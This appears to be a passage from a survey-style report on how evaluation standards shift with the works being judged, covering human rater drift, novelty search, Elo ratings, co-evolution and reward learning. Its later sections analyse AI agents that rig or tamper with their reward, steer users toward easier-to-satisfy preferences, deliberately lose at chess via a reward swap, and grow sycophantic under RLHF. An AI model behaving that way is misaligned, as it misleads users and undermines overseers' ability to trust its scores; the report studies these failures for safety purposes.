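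This claim is stronger than the data support. The interval includes a real gain of 0.45 points, larger than the original 0.29. The correction depends on two ratings of one idea per person, and the reported effect size implies that individual corrected gains had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With that much noise, a study would need roughly 550 researchers, nearly nine times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true corrected gain of 0.29.

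The correction also assumes that any change in the control's score would have applied equally to the AI ideas. But in the second round everyone was reading the control for the second time, which may have made it easier to appreciate, while most of the AI ideas were new. To test for this effect, Zhang and colleagues had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas in both rounds. Their scores rose by only 0.13 on average (interval −0.24 to 0.51). This is evidence against a large effect of repetition, although the interval includes 0.44. It also gives little sign that raters became more generous overall.

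The overlap between the two selections supports the same conclusion. On average, 2.78 of each participant's six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The ideas that appeared in only one round showed a raw gain of 0.57 points, compared with 0.29 for all six. If everyone had the average overlap, scores for the repeated AI ideas must have changed by about (6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) ÷ 2.78, or −0.03 points. This estimate is rough because the overlap varied between people, but it draws on about 175 pairs of ratings, compared with 63 for the control. If scores for repeated AI ideas hardly changed, subtracting 0.44 from the new ones was probably too much.

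Perhaps only the human-written control idea benefited, because it looked better after several weeks of weaker AI ideas. That would be an output-driven shift, but the study can't show it because every participant saw AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues did check whether the quality of the ideas just before the control affected its score. The control scored lower after better ideas, as one would expect if people judged by contrast, but this could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't isolate adaptation between rounds, and list familiarity with the survey and new reading among the other possible causes.

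### Learning from an AI's judgements

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, varied what people saw between their judgements. First, 50 people each viewed 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. The network learned the bias and amplified it, classifying 65% of new arrays as more sad.

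A new group of 50 people did the task alone and showed almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more arrays, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot measured the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, so copying can't explain the results. These first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The average change was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large.

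Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and its own answers did not shift significantly. Part of the difference came from the answers themselves, since the network was more biased and more consistent than people, and part came from how the answers were labelled. By the last block, participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3%, and those who saw human answers labelled as an AI's reached 54.6%.

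The second task, which had a known correct answer, was to estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. People worked with three simple algorithms in varying order. One was always correct, one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one made large random errors. Among 120 participants, the biased algorithm moved people's own estimates from an average of 0.62 percentage points too high to 2.66, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. The accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5, an effect of 0.32. The effects were larger when people worked with one algorithm for longer. In follow-up groups of 50, five blocks of trials with the biased algorithm shifted estimates by 5.0 points, and five with the accurate one cut errors by 3.6.

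Participants also misjudged these influences, reporting that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one when the two effects were equally large. Graders' own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether an AI has changed their standards.

In both experiments, people saw an AI's verdicts on the items they were judging. By this report's definitions, that is the influence of a second judge, and it counts as an output-driven shift only when the AI's verdicts are the outputs being assessed. This influence still matters for evaluation, because a teacher who sees an LLM's suggested mark after every essay is in much the same position as the people in the face task.

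A third experiment, with 100 participants, tested whether seeing AI-generated images changes people's judgments. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, varied by race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, while a control group looked at abstract fractal patterns. When both groups repeated the task, those who had seen the generated pictures chose white men more often than before, and the control group did not. Nobody had told participants that the pictures were answers to learn from. The experiment tested a stereotype rather than a standard of quality, so it does not show whether reading thousands of fluent AI essays changes what a marker considers good writing.

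Exposure to AI text may also affect how people judge the AI itself. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI answers increased users' trust in the AI and their preference for it. Users who always liked flattery would also prefer such answers, so preference alone doesn't show that their standards changed. The distinction matters most for systems trained to win approval, which can gain it either by changing users' standards or by appealing to an existing taste for flattery.

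### How to isolate an output-driven shift

The most informative experiments randomly assign people to see different outputs and then have everyone judge the same test items. For example, researchers could randomly split a group of essay markers, give one half strong essays and the other half weak ones, and then have both halves mark the same twenty average essays. If the markers who saw strong essays give lower marks, the earlier essays have changed the standard, because fatigue, the date and a new instruction from the examination board would affect both halves alike.

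The test essays should be new to all the markers. This avoids the main problems with the then-test and a repeated control, since markers have nothing to remember and no essay benefits from a second reading. Markers should also not know which batch they received, or they may try to compensate. A third group marking an ordinary mixture would show whether strong essays made markers harsher, weak ones made them more generous, or both.

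A test for an effect of AI work in particular must use batches of equal quality. If one group reads weak AI ideas and another reads excellent human ones, a later difference between the groups may come from quality alone. Zhang and colleagues propose a second round with several groups, who would see ideas from a tuned system, an untuned one and one deliberately tuned the wrong way. This would test the tuning more directly, but to learn whether AI ideas had raised the control's score, they would also need a group that saw comparable human ideas in the first round.

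Levari and colleagues compared students' answers while blue dots were still rare, so their results show how people judge in a changed environment, but not how long the shift in judgment lasts. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unclear whether the shift permanently restructures a concept or disappears when the surroundings change back. Giving both groups a second set of common items a week later would help answer this, provided that they did similar work in between.

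These designs need many judges because people already differ in severity. If markers' averages on the twenty common essays have a standard deviation of one point, researchers need about 63 markers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. They would need fewer if every marker also marked another common set before the exposure, since they could then compare each marker's severity before and after.

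## Scores that depend on earlier and rival works

A judge who stays equally strict will still give different scores over time if the scores compare each work with other works. For example, a chess player wins less often after stronger players join the club. Computers calculate some of these scores from explicit formulas, which makes it easy to follow how the standard changes.

### Novelty measured against an archive

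*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) presents a search method that rewards only novelty. It is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies the best members of a population of candidate solutions, with small random changes. A fitness function usually ranks candidates by their progress towards an objective, but this can lead the search into a dead end. If simulated robots in a maze score higher for stopping nearer the exit, the population may settle in a cul-de-sac beside the exit, because every route out of the cul-de-sac first leads further from the exit. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit.

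The program describes each behaviour by a few numbers, such as the place where the robot stops. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here μ_1, …, μ_k are the nearest neighbours of x, and the experimenter chooses k. The record consists of the current population and a permanent archive, which admits a behaviour if its novelty is above a threshold.

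Suppose that works lie along a line, the archive holds works at 0 and 10, k is 2, and the current population is ignored. A new work at 5 is 5 away from both archived works, so it scores 5. Once it has joined the archive, an identical work has neighbours at distances 0 and 5 and scores 2.5. The outputs are the same, so the output term is 0 and the standard term is −2.5. The addition can also lower the scores of works that resemble nothing in the archive. A work at 20 would have scored 15 before the addition (the average of 10 and 20) and scores 12.5 after it (the average of 10 and 15).

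Adding to the archive never raises a work's score, because a new neighbour either replaces a more distant one or makes no difference. But scores can rise when members of the current population die and leave a region emptier. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) hypothesises that the search therefore pushes individuals into unexplored areas first and then back into explored ones, because individuals are never spread perfectly evenly.

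Here the programmer has to specify how outputs change the standard, and the details affect the scores. Some programs archive the most novel individuals, others a random selection. The threshold for entering the archive often moves as well. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) describes a rule that multiplies the threshold by a set factor when too many individuals have entered, and notes that the problems with such adjustments often go unnoticed. According to *BR-NS* (2021), programmers also have to limit the archive's size, because searching it takes longer as it grows. If a program deletes the work at 5 from a full archive, the next copy scores 5 again, as if it were new. *BR-NS* adds that when each behaviour consists of very many numbers, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so the choice of neighbours means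 little.

Novelty search works because its standard changes as its archive of past behaviours grows. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that is at first rewarded for falling over in a new way. Once the archive has filled with falls, the robot can score well only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking. In their experiments, novelty search solved the mazes in significantly fewer attempts than a search guided by distance to the exit, and its two-legged robots walked significantly further. They recommend it mainly for problems where the obvious objective is misleading and the range of possible behaviours is limited.

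All of this evidence comes from fixed measures, whether a robot reached the exit and how far it walked. Novelty scores could not have provided it, because the same score might go to a new kind of fall early in the search and to a new gait later. The program also needs the fixed goal as a stopping condition.

### Works that join the domain

In art and science, people decide which works enter the comparison set. Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, summarise a model from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues. An individual draws on the existing body of work, called the domain, to make something new. The field, which includes critics and audiences, then assesses its novelty and value. Works that the field finds creative enough join the domain, and later creators learn from them and compete with them. Under this model, an original painting that stays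 in an attic does not change the comparison set, which contains only works that the field has accepted.

The model leaves open whether an accepted work also changes what the field values. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) helps examine this question more closely by separating three sets of rules. R determines which concepts are valid members of a domain, T determines how a creator searches for them, and E determines how valuable they are. For example, an expert organist who harmonises a hymn tune in the style of Bach at sight and a student who struggles to do so may share the same R, but they use different techniques and so differ in T. E would determine how their results rank.

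Wiggins builds on cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring a space of ideas and transforming it. In his version of exploration, all three rule sets can stay fixed as concepts are discovered, while only the set of concepts used to judge novelty grows.

Wiggins formalises transformation as changing R, T or both. Boden's standard example is August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had considered only chains, so Kekulé changed R. E stayed the same, because chemists valued his theory for explaining the chemical data, as they had earlier theories. Wiggins generalises this by treating a transformation as valuable if it leads to something new that E already values.

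He also describes how a work can force such a change. Suppose a composer's technique produces ten pieces that break the rules of a style, and the audience values three of them. Wiggins calls this productive aberration. The sensible response is to widen R to include the three good pieces and adjust T to stop producing the other seven. The outputs thus change what counts as valid, while E remains the fixed standard for judging whether the change is justified.

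Wiggins says much less about changes in E, the evaluation rules. He lists modifying E among the possible remedies when a domain contains nothing of value, but calls the method an open question. He also leaves the question of how new ideas might change E to future work. He allows different people to have different versions of E, which would explain why many composers kept to tonal harmony long after modernism arrived.

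Luke and Cronin drop the validity rules. They argue that a ring of carbon atoms was never invalid to Kekulé, only so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. In their model, a transformation changes the "topology" of the space, meaning how likely a creator is to find each new idea given those already found. They distinguish this from changing the value function, which they consider closer to accepting an idea one used to reject than to noticing one that bias had hidden. Each creator in their model still has an aesthetic that can change over time, and creators can share aesthetics and revise their own in response. The model therefore allows the standard of value to change, but it has no formula for how much a given work changes that standard, and Luke and Cronin have not yet tested the model in a working system.

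### Surprise and the fitness function barrier

Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) turns Wiggins's R from a rule about what is valid into a set of expectations that a system learns from every work it observes, including other people's, so works routinely change the standard. The system estimates how likely each possible work is to appear and how confident it is in that estimate. A work is unexpected if the system was confident that it would not appear. If the system gave it a low likelihood but had little confidence, the work is merely inexplicable.

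Their hypothetical example is a program that learns from recipes. When it has seen few recipes of any kind, it cannot explain an eight-hour cooking time. Later, after processing mostly Western recipes, it confidently expects ginger to appear with butter, sugar and flour, so a recipe for ginger-and-soy chicken surprises it. The program then updates its expectations, and a second such recipe should surprise it less. A program that had started with East Asian recipes might not have been surprised at all. E, which is based on users' ratings in this example, does not have to change.

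People may find surprise hard to separate from novelty. Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà (2023), in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, had 43 people rate twenty short pieces of computer-generated music on six-point scales. After excluding three inconsistent raters, they found average scores of 3.72 for novelty, 3.86 for surprise and 4.12 for value. The difference between novelty and surprise was not statistically significant. They conclude that novelty and value are enough for judging unfinished work. The similar averages only weakly support this, since two scales can have the same average even if every piece scores differently on them.

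Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) argue in *Digits that are not* that creative programs face a "fitness function barrier". A program that looks for novelty needs a way to tell which novelties are worth pursuing, so its designer either supplies a fixed evaluation function or has a person rate the results. Either way, the program can find new objects but cannot develop its own criteria for judging them. They note that early critics faulted the first smartphone for lacking a stylus, a complaint that was reasonable only by the standards of older devices.

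Kazakçı and colleagues cite Wiggins for the idea that a creative agent could change its own evaluation rules, though his formal account doesn't go that far. Their own program doesn't change its evaluation rules either. They trained a neural network to take apart and rebuild images of handwritten digits, then used it to generate symbols that look like digits but match none of the ten. They acknowledge that the program has no preferences among these new symbols, but they consider making new types a necessary first step.

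Benzene is a good counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. "Explains the data" is a fixed criterion, yet it favored a kind of theory that nobody had in mind when they adopted it. A fixed function is a more serious barrier when it describes the expected solution in detail, as a requirement for a stylus does. But if a program writes its own standard, its scores could rise either because its works improved or because the standard shifted to favor what it already made. Someone would have to keep the earlier standard to find out which.

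### Valuing a work by what came after it

In the essay "Tradition and the Individual Talent" (1919), the poet T. S. Eliot claimed that existing works form an order, and that a really new work shifts the whole order slightly, changing the relations and values of all the earlier works. An archive like Lehman and Stanley's affects only the scores of works assessed later. Eliot's claim implies that a critic should also rescore the old ones.

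Elgammal and Saleh (2015), in *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks*, devised a method that does this for paintings. They define a creative painting as one that differs from earlier paintings and influences later ones. A program compares the images in a collection and measures how similar each painting is to earlier ones. If the similarity is above a chosen level, credit passes to the earlier painting, because the later one looks derivative. If it is below that level, credit passes to the later painting, because it looks original. The score C of painting i is

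C(p_i) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ_j w_ij C(p_j)/N(p_j)

where N is the number of paintings, w_ij is the strength of the link that passes credit from painting j to painting i, and N(p_j) is the total strength of all the links that pass credit away from j. The constant α sets how much of the score depends on these links. Because painting j passes on a share of its own score, a painting gains more from resemblance to a high-scoring successor than to a low-scoring one.

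The scores in a collection of N paintings add up to one, so the average score is 1/N and falls whenever someone adds paintings, even if they resemble nothing else in the collection. Elgammal and Saleh set α at 0.15 for their main results, so 85% of the total is divided equally among the paintings and only the remaining 15% depends on originality and influence.

A dating error showed how much a score can depend on the comparison set. In a collection of 1,710 works, a grid painting by Piet Mondrian from about 1936 was misdated to around 1910, and it scored among the highest works of that period, ahead of the Cubist works. The error led Elgammal and Saleh to run an experiment they called a time machine. They took ten paintings of one style, gave them random dates around 1600, recalculated every score, and repeated this ten times for each style. Impressionist paintings gained 14.7% on average,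 while Neoclassical paintings, which revive older styles, gained 5.8%. Baroque paintings gained 2.9% when redated to around 1600, but lost 10.2% when moved forward to around 1900. The images never changed, so the gains and losses came entirely from the change in comparison set.

Elgammal and Saleh take the results as evidence that the method works. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, objects that it seems conceptually wrong for a work to become more creative when someone gives it an earlier date, because its true place in time is fundamental to its creativity. The objection is fair if the score is meant to describe an achievement that does not depend on what came before. But any measure of originality must respond to dates somehow, and the Mondrian would have been stranger in 1910. A more serious problem is that the program infers influence from resemblance, so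 a painting moved to 1600 can gain credit for "influencing" works that its painter had studied. The experiment shows that the formula responds to dates in the intended direction, but agreement with art historians about who influenced whom would be stronger evidence that the method works.

The method also cannot assess the influence of recent paintings. The newest works in a collection have no successors, so, as *Creativity and Machine Learning* points out, their scores can reflect only novelty. A painting from last year and a forgotten painting from 1850 may both have no visible followers, but the first has not had time to acquire any. Reweighting the two criteria doesn't solve this. When Elgammal and Saleh gave originality nine times the weight of influence in a set of religious paintings, modern works scored higher, and when they reversed the weights, early works did. A fairer comparison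 would give every painting the same period, say fifty years, to gain followers, but it could not assess any painting less than fifty years old.

*DeepCreativity* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2022) judges works against a fixed historical period, using neural networks trained on nineteenth-century American poems. One network estimates a poem's value from how closely it resembles real poems of the period. A second classifies the poem by literary movement, and novelty is highest when every known movement is rated equally likely. A third predicts the text word by word, and a poem is surprising if learning from it would change the network a lot. The program calculates that change without updating the network, so a repeated poem gets the same surprise score each time.

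This method can score the value of a poem written today, but the score measures how well the poem would fit into the nineteenth century. Franceschelli and Musolesi expected later poems to score higher for novelty and surprise and lower for value, and they found that novelty did rise with distance from the training period. They defend choosing a period by arguing that value always depends on context. But the method replaces influence on the future with resemblance to the past, so a poem that founded a movement could score badly because it resembled nothing before it.

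### Ratings from pairwise contests

Some evaluators compare works in pairs and turn the results into ratings. The best-known system comes from Arpad Elo, a physicist who designed it for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 1500 should score about 76% against opponents rated 1300 and about 24% against opponents rated 1700. After each game, a player's rating goes up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. If the largest possible change is 20 points, a win over a 1300-rated opponent adds about 5 points and a win over a 1700-rated opponent adds about 15.

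Suppose the player rated 1500 leaves a club of 1300-rated members for a club of 1700-rated members. Their win rate drops from 76% to 24% although they play exactly as before, but their rating should stay near 1500 because the formula accounts for opponents' strength. This works only if enough people have played in both clubs. If members of the two clubs never play each other, their ratings can't be compared.

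The same problem arises when comparing ratings from different years. Elo's formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. If all the members of a closed club improve equally, their results against each other stay the same and so do their ratings. Ratings can also rise without any improvement, because a newcomer who starts at 1500, loses 100 points and quits leaves those points with the remaining members.

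The scale therefore needs a fixed point. A club could keep an old chess program, never change its code or hardware, and define its rating as 1500. If an average member used to score 50% against the program and now scores 76%, that member's rating should be 1700, even though they still win half their games against other members.

The rules of chess determine who has won, but a judge decides contests between essays, designs or chatbot answers, so their ratings can change with the judge's preferences as well as with the pool of rivals. Suppose that in spring answer A beats answer B in 76% of comparisons, and that by autumn A's win rate against the whole pool has fallen from 60% to 35%. If the autumn judges still prefer A to B 76% of the time, stronger rivals are the likely explanation. If they now prefer A to B only half the time, their preferences have changed, because both answers are the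 same as before and no new rival takes part in that comparison. The judges may have seen too many answers in A's style.

Fixing A's rating at 1500 would hide this second change, because the rating would stay there whatever the judges came to think of A. To detect changing preferences, an evaluator must track the gap between the ratings of at least two unchanged answers. In the example, the gap would shrink from 200 points to zero. This method would still miss a change that affects both answers equally, such as a new dislike of long answers if A and B are the same length.

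Elo's formula also assumes that all players can be ranked on one line from weakest to strongest, but rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked this way. In a pool with 80% scissors, 10% rock and 10% paper, a player who always chooses rock scores 85%, counting draws as half. The formula predicts that score for someone about 300 points stronger than their opponents. If the pool changes to 80% paper, 10% rock and 10% scissors, the same player scores 15% and looks about 300 points weaker. No fixed rating for rock can predict its results in both pools.

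### Co-evolution and tests against ancestors

Circular relations of this kind cause trouble in co-evolution, where a program evolves competitors whose scores depend on one another. For example, simulated pursuers may score by catching evaders, while the evaders score by escaping. Researchers hope that the two sides will drive each other to improve. Lehman and Stanley report several impressive successes but also common failures. Both sides may settle into mediocre strategies or cycle through the same behaviours without getting better. One side may also get so far ahead that the scores no longer distinguish good competitors from bad ones, as when every pursuer catches every evader. Similar dangers arise when developers train an AI system and its judge together.

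The ordinary scores don show whether the populations are progressing or cycling. If pursuers catch half of the evaders in every generation, both sides may have become much faster, or neither may have changed. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) named this problem after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. To address it, they saved the best individuals from each generation and tested current individuals against opponents from earlier generations.

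These made-up results show how such a test helps. In each case, the pursuers of generations 10, 20 and 30 all caught 50% of the evaders from their own generation. The table shows the share of evaders that the best pursuer from generation 30 catches.

| What happened | Evaders of generation 10 | Evaders of generation 20 | Evaders of generation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides improved | 90% | 70% | 50% |
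| Neither side changed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The sides cycled | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The first column gives the new output's score under the old standard, which ordinary marking does not provide. If both sides improved, the pursuers' output term between generations 10 and 30 is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points. The standard term is 50 − 90 = −40 because the evaders also improved, so the two terms cancel. In the cycling case, the output term is −40 when measured from generation 10 and +40 from generation 20. An experimenter who tested against only one set of ancestors could report either a decline or an advance, so it is important to test against many.

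A population can do poorly against ancestors without having become worse overall. Pursuers may lose the skill of catching evaders that dodge to the left if no evader has done so for fifty generations. This loss is harmless if they will only ever meet current evaders, but serious if they might meet others. Good results are also limited evidence, because all the ancestors come from the same evolutionary history, and a pursuer that beats them all may still fail against an evader from a separate run. Once pursuers catch all the old evaders, the test cannot measure further improvement.

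Testing the best pursuer from each of 100 generations against the best evader from the same generation and every earlier one takes 5,050 pairings (100 × 101 ÷ 2), and each pairing may need several runs from different starting positions. Using only every tenth generation cuts the number to 55, but a cycle that repeats every ten generations would look like no change.

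## Rewards that the learning system can influence

Weak essays can make a marker more lenient, although nobody writes them for that purpose. By contrast, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a system more reward, which can sometimes include changing the standard that sets the reward.

### The parallel between marking and rewarding

Writing a reward function is much the same task as writing a mark scheme. The system's behaviour is the output being assessed, the reward function is the standard, and the judge is the source of feedback, which may be a person or a reward model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers usually arrive at a reward function. They start with a simple one, watch the system score highly by doing something unintended, add a requirement and try again. A teacher who revises criteria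 during marking does the same. In reward learning, a program revises the reward function by inferring it from people's feedback.

In the example of the fifty essays, the students who left out a citation were not trying to get the deduction dropped. A policy differs from the essays because it goes through thousands of rounds of training, which can favour behaviour that changes the standard even without any intent to do so. If some of a chatbot's answers happen to make users easier to please, and training counts those users' later ratings, such answers will become more common.

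Whether training rewards an assistant for changing its user's preferences depends on which ratings count towards which behaviour. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many interactions, which may steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rated each action separately, and each action were trained only on its own rating, the assistant might still change the user's preferences, but the higher ratings that followed would not count in favour of the action that caused the change.

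The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways for a system to tamper with its reward. It can rewrite the code of the reward function, influence the users who train a reward model, or manipulate the inputs that the reward function receives. The first two change the standard, but manipulating the inputs, for instance by covering a camera, does not, because an old output with accurate inputs would still get its old score.

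### An agent that learns its own reward function

Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function and tries to maximise it at the same time. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this n times. The full record, h_n = a_1 o_1 … a_n o_n, is its complete history. A reward function R gives every complete history a number. A reward-learning process, written ρ, gives the probability that R is the right reward function after a given history:

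P(R | h_n, ρ)

In the notation used earlier for shifting standards, ρ corresponds to F, the rule by which outputs alter the standard.

The agent chooses a policy π. It does not know which environment μ it is in, but it has a prior ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect, measured by whichever reward function it ends up with:

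V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

The history h determines both how well the agent did, through R(h), and which reward function is used, through P(R | h, ρ). The agent can therefore raise V either by doing better or by bringing about a history that leads to an easier reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit the second option. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that for every R and every complete history

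P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

In words, facts about the world settle which reward function is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts.

The weaker property is unriggability. Let e_ρ(h_n) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h_n. A process is unriggable if, from any point h_m onwards, the expected value

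Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy. The agent's actions may affect what it learns, but they cannot push the expected result in either direction. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

### Asking a parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and can ask one parent, whose answer settles the choice. The banker reward function always gives 10 and the doctor reward function always gives 1. Whether the child can influence the process depends on what the parents might say.

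First, suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour either career. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the right reward function is determined by a fact about the world (what both parents think), and asking either parent reveals it. The child expects a reward of 5.5 whichever parent they ask.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child still expects 5.5 from asking either parent, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines which career is right. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right without knowing what the father would have said. If facts alone settled the matter, banking would therefore have to be right even when the father would say "doctor".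 By the same reasoning, medicine would have to be right even when the mother would say "banker", so both careers would have to be right when the parents disagree this way, which is impossible.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because asking the mother yields a reward of 10 and asking the father yields 1. The child learns nothing from asking and picks the parent whose answer sets the easier standard.

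A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse on every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1, under both reward functions, for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 instead of 1. But asking the father would have scored one point higher on both the banker function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor function (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process leads to it under some relabelling that replaces the reward functions but keeps the structure the same.

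### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess. Normally, when the agent plays White, it gets a reward of 1 if White wins, and when it plays Black, it gets a reward of 1 for any other result. Before the toss, the agent can swap these two reward functions without swapping sides.

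Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. The average doesn't show the connection between the reward function and the side the agent plays.

The paper proves that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. In the uninfluenceable version of the career example with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, which gives 14.5. If they would disagree, it is half of each, which gives 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these worlds equally likely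 and expects (14.5 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 10, as before.

The two processes give every policy the same value, so the agent behaves the same way under both. The chess player's process is also unriggable, so there must be an uninfluenceable process under which the player's best policy is still to make the swap and lose. Uninfluenceability stops the agent from influencing the reward function, but someone still has to make sure that the function depends on the right facts.

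### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a card and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the card itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had they never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a card, because its card is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained in that case.

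In general, the designers choose a default policy π and define the right reward function as the one that the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) relates this construction to a more general method, in which designers identify a delicate part of the world, here the reward function, and remove the agent's incentive to control it.

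The paper tests the construction in a gridworld, a simulated grid of 4 × 3 squares. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and is worth 10 under the banker function. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 under the doctor function. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Every move costs 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two reward functions equal weight.

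The standard agent learns its reward function from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so it always treats the reward function she would name as the right one. The table gives the reward for each agent's best learned policy. "True reward" is the standard agent's reward under the function the mother would name.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
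|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know in advance what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent walks to the mother and back because the banker function becomes certain only when it hears the answer. In the second row, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", but until it hears this the money is still worth half of 10, so it takes the money without asking. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer.

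The second row is the strongest evidence for the construction, because both parents agree and the standard agent ignores them. The third row is weaker evidence, because the standard agent's true reward is low only because the experiment treats the mother as the authority, which is also how the counterfactual agent defines the right answer. If the default policy were to visit the father, the standard agent's choice would have been correct. The construction moves the choice of standard from the agent to the designers, who make it when they pick a default policy.

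The designers also need precise definitions. An agent that must do what its mother would have said if asked needs to know what counts as a mother and what counts as asking. It needs a model good enough to predict her answer, which it may never hear. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal in advance.

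That is a serious drawback when people discover what they want by reading outputs. In the example of the fifty essays, a counterfactual standard would be the mark scheme the teacher would have used without seeing any of them. It would stop the teacher from becoming more lenient as they got used to missing citations, but it would also stop them from adjusting the marking after discovering that the question was unclear.

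*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) allows for people whose preferences change regardless of what the system does. It calls a reward uninfluenceable if the reward changes in the same way under every policy as it would if the system did nothing. This definition does not settle whether earlier or later preferences should count.

### More flattery from a fixed reward

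In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score highly with a reward model. If the reward model stays fixed during this training, the language model cannot influence it. The loop that Armstrong and colleagues describe occurs only when new outputs lead to new judgements, such as when developers retrain the reward model in rounds.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal even when its outputs don't affect the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the tendency of language models to affirm users' beliefs even when they are false. They treat the reward as fixed and assume the usual training objective, which favours high reward and penalises moving far from the original model. Training that fully optimised this objective would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescale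 the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of its answers, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correcting one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 64% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 2, although the reward model's standard does not change. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, the share would still be below 3% at β = 1, because optimisation needs some variation in the answers. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. An increase in flattery after training is therefore not evidence that users have come to like flattery more.

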